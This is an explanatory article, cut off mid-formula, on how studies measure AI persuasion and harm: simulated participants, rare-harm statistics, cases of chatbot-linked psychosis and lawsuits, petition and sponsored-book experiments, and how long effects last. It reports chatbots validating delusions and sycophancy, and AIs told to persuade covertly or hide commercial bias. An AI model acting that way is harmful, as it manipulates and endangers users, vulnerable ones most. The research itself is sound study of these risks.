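Some researchers use simulated participants on purpose, since they are cheap, quick and impossible to harm. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested whether simulated participants behave like real ones. The paper's abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants, although the study's three groups started with about 1,200 each. The first group was real Americans from CloudResearch. In the second, a language model played those same people, using their demographics and traits, and in the third it played people the researchers had invented.

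Everyone either read a fixed statement about climate change and plastic or had a five-round chat with an AI that encouraged greener behaviour. On a scale of sustainable consumption, rescaled here to 0–100, real people's scores rose by 1.7 points, their simulated versions' by 13.9, and the invented people's by 24.6.

For one question, participants reported how much single-use plastic they consumed, which a few minutes of conversation cannot change. Real people's answers stayed the same, but those of their simulated versions shifted by 21 points out of 100. A language model playing a person seems to change its answers to fit the apparent purpose of the conversation.

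The simulations also poorly predicted what would work. Doudkin and colleagues used 15,000 simulated participants to compare seven ways of persuading people, and kept four of the best performers. With real people, almost none of the four had a detectable effect. The control group's statement was itself persuasive, which makes the chats look weaker than they would against an unrelated text. But real people also barely moved from their own starting points, so the choice of control explains only part of the gap between the simulated and real results.

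This is one study on one topic, and newer models may imitate people better. Still, a developer that tested a chatbot only on simulated users could badly overestimate its influence and might not learn which version was more persuasive.

AI respondents could distort the results of an ordinary study. Suppose real people move by 1.7 points and AI respondents by 24.6, as in the figures above, and neither moves in a control group that reads something unrelated. If 1% of the sample is AI, the measured effect is 0.99 × 1.7 + 0.01 × 24.6 = 1.9 points, slightly more than the true effect. If 10% is AI, it is 4.0 points, more than double the true effect. If the AI respondents ignored the chatbot instead, a 10% share would reduce the measured effect to 1.5 points.

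## Can a small average effect hide serious harm to a few people?

One-session studies mostly lack people in crisis, but recruiting them would solve only part of the problem. The main result is usually an average, which doesn't show how much the effect varies from person to person. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, for example, about a third of the control group dropped their mistaken economic belief entirely, so many of the others presumably moved much less than the average.

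Suppose a chatbot moves 1% of its users by 1 SD and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.01 SD. By the 16/d² rule, a study would need 16/0.01² = 160,000 people per group to detect it. A study of ordinary size would most likely find no significant effect.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a chatbot helps 5% of people and harms another 5% by the same amount, the average effect is zero in a study of any size.

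### Harm too rare for a study to include

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. If 1,000 people in a study talk to it, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. If half of the 1,000 are in a control group instead, the chance is about 5%. Researchers would need about 30,000 people talking to the chatbot for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

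When a study finds no cases of harm among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If none of 1,000 participants are harmed, the product could still harm about 3 in every 1,000 users, which would be 300,000 people for a product with 100 million users.

If someone becomes ill during a study, that also doesn't show the chatbot was the cause, because some people would have become ill anyway. If one person in 10,000 would have had a crisis during the study without the chatbot, and the chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 people per group to detect the difference. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants in total. All of these figures assume that one short chat can cause the harm. A one-session study of any size would miss harm that takes weeks of conversation to develop.

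### Searching the data for the few

Researchers can look for uneven effects by splitting participants into subgroups, such as older and younger people, but subgroups are small, which makes effects harder to detect. For example, if 10% of the people in a study with 400 per group have a history of mental illness, each group has only 40 such people. The smallest effect the study can reliably detect is then 0.63 SD for them, compared with 0.2 SD for all participants.

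Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. Each test has a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no real effect, so with 20 independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. Researchers can set a stricter threshold of 0.25% for each test, but this nearly doubles the sample they need. They can also choose a few subgroups in advance if they know which traits make people vulnerable.

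It is tempting to skip the traits and simply call whoever moved most "susceptible". But people's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so some participants will show a big change by luck. A better test is to bring everyone back for a second conversation on a new topic and see whether the same people move again. (A model trained on users' reactions might learn to single out such people as well.)

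Another approach is to compare the whole spread of answers in the two groups. If a chatbot moves 1% of people by 5 SD, the average shifts by only 0.05 SD, but the standard deviation grows by about 12%. Researchers can also count extreme answers. The table gives the sample sizes for each method, assuming that answers in the control group follow a bell curve and that an "extreme" answer is more than 3 SD above that group's average:

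| Who the chatbot moves | Average effect | People per group to detect the average | People per group to detect extra extreme answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.2 SD | 0.2 SD | 400 | about 21,000 |
| 1% of people, by 1 SD | 0.01 SD | 160,000 | about 500,000 |
| 1% of people, by 5 SD | 0.05 SD | 6,400 | about 1,000 |

Counting extreme changes works well only when a few people change enormously and the measure can record changes that large. Scores on the ten-point scale used by Sabour and colleagues have an SD of about 2.7, so nobody's score can move by more than about 3.3 SD. A participant who slightly prefers a bad fitness tracker to everything else and one who would borrow money to buy it can both answer 10.

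### Estimates of how many users are in crisis

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of three kinds of trouble:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per 100 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
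| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations, and mania is a state of extreme energy and agitation. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added up. More importantly, the figures count people who show signs of trouble while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Many would have been in trouble without it, and it may have helped some of them.

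The figures are uncertain even as counts. Imagine that 50 of every 100,000 users really show signs of psychosis, and that a detection system catches 45 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag about 145 people, nearly three times the true number, and about 100 of them would be false alarms. Researchers can correct for this if they know the system's error rates, but with events this rare, a small mistake in those rates changes the estimate a lot. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

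In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenage use. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers that release and a report that protections for suicidal teenagers had not worked as intended.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the medical notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently got worse through chatbot use. According to Neuroscience News, a Danish team found 38 cases of apparent harm among nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, or about 0.07%.

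Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate "converges with" OpenAI's, but the two measure different things. Theirs is the share of psychiatric patients with a documented chatbot problem over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs in one week. The hospital counts are also probably too low. According to PsyPost's report on the Danish study, doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers found only the patients who happened to mention them.

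### Clinical cases

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with her brother.

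She recovered on antipsychotic medication and relapsed three months later. By then she was using chatbots heavily again, but she had also come off the antipsychotic, restarted a prescription stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. Any of these could have contributed. She was also now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

The chatbot's role is just as hard to isolate in other published cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, but she also had a low fever and had not slept at all for a week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) attributes the psychosis to substance use in its title.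 The 19-year-old in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he started spending most evenings with an AI.

### Lawsuits

Families and former users have made similar claims in court, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, among other things. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

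These remain allegations. The parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make it subject to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI maintains. In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, claims that the chatbot fed his delusions. In April, a judge ruled that a parallel suit in state court was not enough reason to dismiss the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not address what caused the deaths.

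State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. They also cite its models' sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged.

One of the newest lawsuits by families concerns Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT steered him, unprompted, towards the idea that life is suffering. If a court accepted both claims, the case would be unusually strong evidence that a chatbot can start a crisis as well as deepen one. It still wouldn't show how often this happens, because lawyers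 choose which cases to bring and people who weren't harmed don't sue.

### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

Perhaps troubled people simply use chatbots more. Someone who can't sleep, has withdrawn from friends and is beginning to form strange beliefs has good reason to talk to something that is always available. People have also been building new technologies into their delusions for over a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*.

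Some people who use chatbots would develop psychosis anyway. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at these ages. If chatbots had no effect, and people about to fall ill used them at the same rate as everyone else, about 22% of new cases at that age would still involve someone who had asked an AI for such advice. A 2026 review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

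Chat transcripts partly answer this objection because they show who introduced an idea and how the chatbot responded. In the case described by Pierre and colleagues, the patient raised the idea about her brother and the chatbot encouraged it. Tests of the models provide similar evidence. In one, reported by Psychiatric News, the odds of a less appropriate response from the free version of ChatGPT were 43 times higher for psychotic prompts than for ordinary ones, and for a more recent paid version they were nine times higher.

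But transcripts can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and researchers tend to collect them from people who have already come to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the logs of 19 people, recruited through a survey about chatbot harm and a support organisation. The researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions. This is a sensible way to study what a spiral looks like, but it can't show how many people have equally odd conversations and are fine.

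In the Vanderbilt records, chatbots seem to have worsened an illness more often than they created one. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbot use amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 cases and brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen patients were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. The researchers also note that 24 cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was to blame, because over half of the study period fell after its release, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing.

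Chatbots have probably made some people's delusions worse. There is much less evidence that they often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and there is no good estimate of how often either happens.

### How to measure rare harm ethically

A case-control study starts with people who already have the rare condition, so researchers don't have to wait for it to appear or expose anyone to danger. They compare these people's earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who are well. Suppose 30% of patients with a first psychotic episode had been heavy users, compared with 20% of the healthy group. The odds ratio is (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8) = 1.7, so for a rare condition, heavy users have roughly 1.7 times the risk. Researchers could detect this difference with about 300 people in each group. If one person in 10,000 develops the condition, they would have to follow more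 than 400,000 heavy users and as many other people over time to detect the same difference.

Chatbot use may increase because someone is becoming ill, which makes it hard to tell whether the use contributed to the illness. Researchers therefore need dated logs from before the first symptoms, and they need to match people on sleep, drug use and psychiatric history. A study planned at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford will compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Including logs from similar people who stayed well would provide better evidence about cause.

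Researchers can also run an experiment on people at high risk, known as an enriched sample. It would be wrong to give them a manipulative chatbot. But researchers could recruit people who have recovered from psychosis and already use chatbots, and randomly give half of them a version with stronger safeguards. Clinicians would monitor everyone and stop the trial early if one group did clearly worse. If 10% of people using the ordinary version and 5% of those using the version with stronger safeguards relapsed, about 430 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply only to people at high risk, and would measure only the harm that the safeguards prevent.

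Researchers may not need to wait for full relapses. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for tracking how users change over days or weeks, and lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the possible early signs. These signs are more common than psychosis and easier to treat, but researchers would have to show that they predict it.

Only AI companies have enough users to study rare harms in the general public. A company with a safer model ready could release it to a random half of its users a few weeks early. Detecting a 10% fall in a problem that affects 0.07% of users each week would take about 2 million people per group, which is feasible for a service as large as ChatGPT. But the company couldn't rely on signs of distress in the chats, because a model that changes the subject might reduce those signs without making anyone healthier. It would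 need another measure, such as follow-up surveys or the medical records of users who agree to share them.

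## Does a changed opinion lead to changed behaviour?

Most one-session studies end by asking participants to rate their opinions, but the worst harms come from what people do, such as sending money to a scammer or refusing a vaccine. The studies overstate the danger if ratings change more easily than behaviour, and understate it if an AI can get people to act without changing their ratings.

### The gap between saying and doing

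In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was common in the US, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one refused them. LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, and over 90% of those that replied said no (*Attitudes vs. Actions*, 1934). The comparison is rough, since whoever answered the letter may never have met the couple. Turning away strangers on paper is also easier than turning away two people standing at the desk, which is one reason attitudes and actions differ.

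Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 SD and behaviour by 0.36 SD, a little over half as much. Changing attitudes may affect behaviour even less, because someone can come to like a charity without planning to give it anything.

Whether AI or humans look more persuasive can also depend on the outcome measured. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments that compared AI with human communicators. The two were about equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing people's stated intentions.

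Outcomes can be ranked roughly by how much they cost the participant:

| Outcome | Example | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Agreeing with a petition on a seven-point scale | None |
| Stated intention | Saying that one would sign it | None |
| Token payment | Giving away part of a study bonus | Pennies to a few pounds |
| Real petition or donation | Signing with a name and email address, or giving one's own money | Some privacy or money |
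| Purchase | Buying a recommended product | Its price |
| Lasting conduct | Changing one's diet or source of news | Effort for months or years |

### An experiment with real petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both ratings and actions. They ran two experiments on Prolific, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults in total. They assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs.

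Participants rated the petition and the organisation behind it, chatted with an AI for about seven minutes, and rated both again. The AI was told to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition. To count as having signed, they had to enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and submit the form. They could give up at any point.

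The persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second increase seems to have been from about 21% to about 40%, based on figures in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the UK AI Security Institute's review *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). At those levels, out of 100 people who talked to the persuasive AI, about 20 signed who otherwise would not have, and about 60 still didn't sign. The larger effect in the second experiment doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive, because the researchers had also changed the AI's instructions and two of the petitions.

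The first experiment included other ways to help the cause. Participants who had the persuasive chat gave an average of 8p more from bonuses of between 50p and £4. They could also click a button up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for the organisation, and they made 2.3 more clicks than the control group. That result depended heavily on a single petition about child poverty. These scales aren't directly comparable, but the AI seems to have been better at getting signatures than at getting money or effort. (It may still be better at this than people are: in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers.)

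Opinions changed much less than signing did. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who say yes. With 21% signing, that is √(0.21 × 0.79) = 0.41, so the 19.7-point rise in signing is about 0.48 SD, roughly three times the effect on support. By the 16/d² rule, where d is the effect in SDs, a study would need about 70 people per group to detect the effect on signing and about 700 to detect the effect on support. Researchers who ran a small study and asked only for ratings could easily have concluded that the AI had no effect.

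### Different arguments, different people

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the chats that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18.

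Neither correlation is significantly different from zero, but they are based on only 15 and eight data points. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

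The results for factual arguments are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give people information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but the two kinds of chat raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, giving information changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7. A developer that compared two models only by opinion ratings could therefore misjudge which is more dangerous.

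The AI also seems to have changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and to have gained extra signatures mainly from people who did. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating. But it is plausible, because someone who already rates a petition 6 out of 7 can be persuaded to sign it without changing their rating.

Political campaigns treat persuading opponents and mobilising supporters as separate jobs. For AI risk, mobilisation may matter more. A chatbot could do serious harm without changing anyone's opinion if it encouraged people who already sympathised with an extremist group to act. Signing a petition about trees is very different from acting for an extremist group, so the experiment can't show how likely this harm is, but a study that measured only opinions would not detect it at all.

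### Choosing a book with an AI's help

In the study by Sabour and colleagues, participants shopped for an imaginary person. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers, recruited from Prolific, to each choose one book for themselves from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. During the study, both the participants and the researchers expected that participants would receive the book they chose, but the researchers later had to pay them its price instead.

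The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people should pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if promotion has no effect. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the simplest chat, the AI listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, its instructions were to persuade people to choose sponsored books:

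| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion that the AI tried to hide | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of correct guesses participants made about which books the AI was promoting. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

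The fairest comparison is between the first two chats, which differed only in the AI's instructions. Persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 points. Sabour and colleagues found a similar effect of 33.1 points for decisions about money. The two studies measured different things, so the match is partly luck. But it suggests that an AI can steer people about as well when they are choosing for themselves, at least when little is at stake.

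Only 22.3% of people in the main persuasion group reported noticing any bias, and 14.6% did when the AI tried to hide it. With the warning and labels, the share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison is also a little less reliable because the labelled version ran a few weeks later with new participants. The models praised the sponsored books at length and described the others flatly or warned people about them, but they rarely told outright lies. Conversations with more warnings about the other books were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, although that doesn't prove the warnings were the cause.

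After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Only 30–39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions of the study. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI created real conviction, since people it had persuaded were no more likely to give up their choice. But the low share who kept the book also shows that most participants cared little about it, which made their choice easy to influence.

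Suppose people kept 35% of books, sponsored or not, when offered $1 instead. Then about 21% of the persuaded group ended up with a sponsored book they preferred to $1 (0.612 × 0.35), compared with about 9% of those who had the neutral chat (0.268 × 0.35). The gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 12. The AI still more than doubled the rate, but a seller, or anyone estimating how much money people might lose, would care about the smaller gap.

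When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasion groups. Most people who had kept a book still wanted it. They may have been right, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random and they were no worse than the others on average. The experiment shows that an AI can change what people choose, but it wasn't designed to test whether an AI can persuade them to make a bad choice.

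### When only the rating changes

Belief ratings can also change without much effect on behaviour. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Both kinds of chat changed people's beliefs substantially. But the chats in favour of the theory had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while the chats against it had a large effect. Perhaps people hesitate to repeat in public something they have only just started to believe. If real posts follow the same pattern, belief ratings overstate how far an AI could spread a conspiracy theory through the people it talks to.

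Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that most researchers in this field have reduced persuasion to a short-term change in attitudes. They would also count changes in behaviour, long-term changes in belief, and changes in how people look for information. Their examples come from transcripts of DebunkBot, a chatbot that other researchers had instructed to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Surveys before and after those chats found that belief fell on average, but the transcripts also contain a lot of resistance, especially from the people most committed to a theory. Some treated the chatbot as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

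A lower rating after such a chat could mean that the person found the evidence convincing, deferred to a machine that seemed to know everything, or was tired of arguing. People with these different reasons might behave quite differently from one another a week later. Transcripts can help distinguish the reasons, but they can't show what anyone did afterwards, so they don't fill the gap that Wardle and colleagues identify. Their argument is also specifically about using AI to correct false beliefs. The petition experiments are better evidence for the general point because they measured opinions and actions in the same people.

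### From a signature to a costly decision

Signing a petition at the end of a paid study is still very different from making a decision with serious consequences alone. Participants were paid to pay attention, and the form appeared minutes after the AI had tried to persuade them. Outside the study, someone would have to keep listening to the chatbot without being paid, remember the petition and find it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of engagement may be hard to achieve outside a paid survey, and that their results may not apply to higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

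Some participants may also have signed to please the researchers. In the money games run by de Quidt and colleagues, the average gap due to this kind of demand effect was 0.13 standard deviations. The standard deviation here is 0.41, so the same gap would account for about 5 of the 19.7 points. That would still leave a large effect, but signing takes only a minute and has few consequences.

People usually have time to think and consult others before they move their savings or stop taking a medicine, which gives them a chance to reject bad advice. So opinion ratings probably understate how easily an AI can get sympathetic people to do something small, and overstate how easily it can get anyone to do something risky or demanding. The evidence for the first claim is better because it comes from two large experiments. The second claim rests mostly on older research about intentions and on the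 small effects on donations and effort.

Researchers could test the second claim by separating the request from the chat. A few days after the conversation, an organisation with no visible link to the study could ask each participant for a signature, a donation of their own money or an evening of volunteering, chosen at random. If the AI's effect shrank steadily as the requests became more demanding, researchers would have a basis for estimating its effect on decisions too serious to include in an experiment.

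## Do the effects fade, last or build up with repeated exposure?

One-session studies measure people straight after the chat, so they can't show whether an effect fades within days or grows over months of regular use.

Retention is the share of an initial effect that remains at a later measurement. If a chatbot moves people 10 points away from a control group and they are still 4 points away a month later, retention is 40%.

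### After a single conversation

Early evidence suggested that the effects last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with it. Relative to the control group, the AI lowered belief by 16.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second.

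The researchers surveyed participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Over the two months, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points (95% confidence interval: −2.2 to 2.3). About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if they had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Those figures come from the original article, which the researchers have since corrected. In 2026 the journal Science issued a warning about it, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which says the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. Its revised abstract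 still reports that belief fell by about 20% and the effect remained two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

A larger and longer follow-up had very different results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers assigned the AI or human at random and didn't tell participants which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

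The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to world-champion debaters:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

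The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

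In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people, about two-thirds of the total, rated their policies again, most of them after about ten months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 0.4 to 3.3). The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

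In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. About four and a half months later, participants who returned got a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither effect was still detectable, and the gap between the AI and the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7p to 1.4p (−2.2p to 5.0p).

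The charity kept the original donations, though. When the harm is a single act, such as a bank transfer to a scammer, the effect only has to last until the person acts. How long the effect lasts matters more for harms that depend on a lasting change of mind, such as refusing medical treatment for years.

A much smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), found lasting change. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts, such as promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. For some of the acts, a chatbot then argued for a more lenient view if the participant's rating was above the midpoint and a stricter view if it was below. Participants discussed the other acts with a neutral chatbot. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

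When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 before the chat to 6.98 straight after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of the neutral acts also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting that decline leaves a fall of 0.47 points at both times, so the effect lasted but did not grow. The paper describes the effect as growing stronger over time, but the difference between 6.98 and 6.81 is not statistically significant.

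Chance could also produce some of this pattern. Someone who happens to rate an act unusually high will tend to rate it lower next time, even without a chatbot, and that change does not wear off. Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, such changes would look like lasting persuasion. They would mostly cancel out among the neutral acts, where high and low ratings were mixed. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but 47 people from one university's mailing lists and online adverts are too few to settle how long moral persuasion lasts.

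### Why some effects last longer

The conspiracy study followed up after two months and the policy study after about ten, but this probably doesn't explain their different results. If the policy effect had faded at a constant rate, about two-thirds of it would have remained after two months. The same rate of fading in the conspiracy study would have reduced the 16.8-point effect by more than 5 points, which is well outside the margin of error. Other follow-ups of AI persuasion have also been short, such as the one-month follow-up in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), so evidence is missing for the period between two and ten months.

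The topic may matter more. People keep hearing about current policies from newspapers, politicians and friends, and each new message can move an opinion back towards where it started. Many conspiracy theories come up less often. This explanation is partly guesswork, because the comparison doesn't show what participants heard between the chat and the follow-up.

A counter-message can undo an effect. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the increase in belief after an AI argued in favour of conspiracy theories. Researchers owe a correction to anyone they have misled, and Sabour and colleagues also told their participants the truth at the end. A follow-up would therefore show how people fare after learning that they were manipulated, whereas victims outside a study may never find out. Most of the good evidence on how long effects last concerns arguments that researchers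 don't have to correct.

How long the effects last could also depend on what people learn from the conversation. In the conspiracy study, the AI responded to the evidence each believer had offered. Someone who learns that a suspicious photograph has an ordinary explanation can recall that explanation whenever the subject comes up. In the policy study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a quarter of an hour, and few people would remember many of them ten months later. But the human persuaders made far fewer claims and their effects did not last any better, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

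Some differences in how well effects last may be due to drop-out. Suppose a chatbot has a lasting effect of 10 points on 70 people out of 100 and no lasting effect on the other 30. The true average is 7 points, but if only the 70 return for the follow-up, the researchers will measure 10. In the policy study, similar shares of people returned from the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained after several corrections for drop-out.

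Demand effects would distort retention the other way. If a third of the policy study's immediate effect came from participants trying to please the researchers, only 8.6 of the 12.9 points were real persuasion. If participants were no longer doing this by the follow-up, retention of the real effect would be 1.9/8.6 = 22% rather than 14%. The researchers argue that politeness is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't rule out politeness as an explanation for some of the 11 points that disappeared.

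### A model of repeated conversations

Suppose someone has one persuasive chat a week. Let m(t) be the total shift in their opinion straight after chat number t. Let r be the share of that shift that survives until the next chat, and let d be the dose, the extra shift that each chat adds. Then:

m(t+1) = r·m(t) + d

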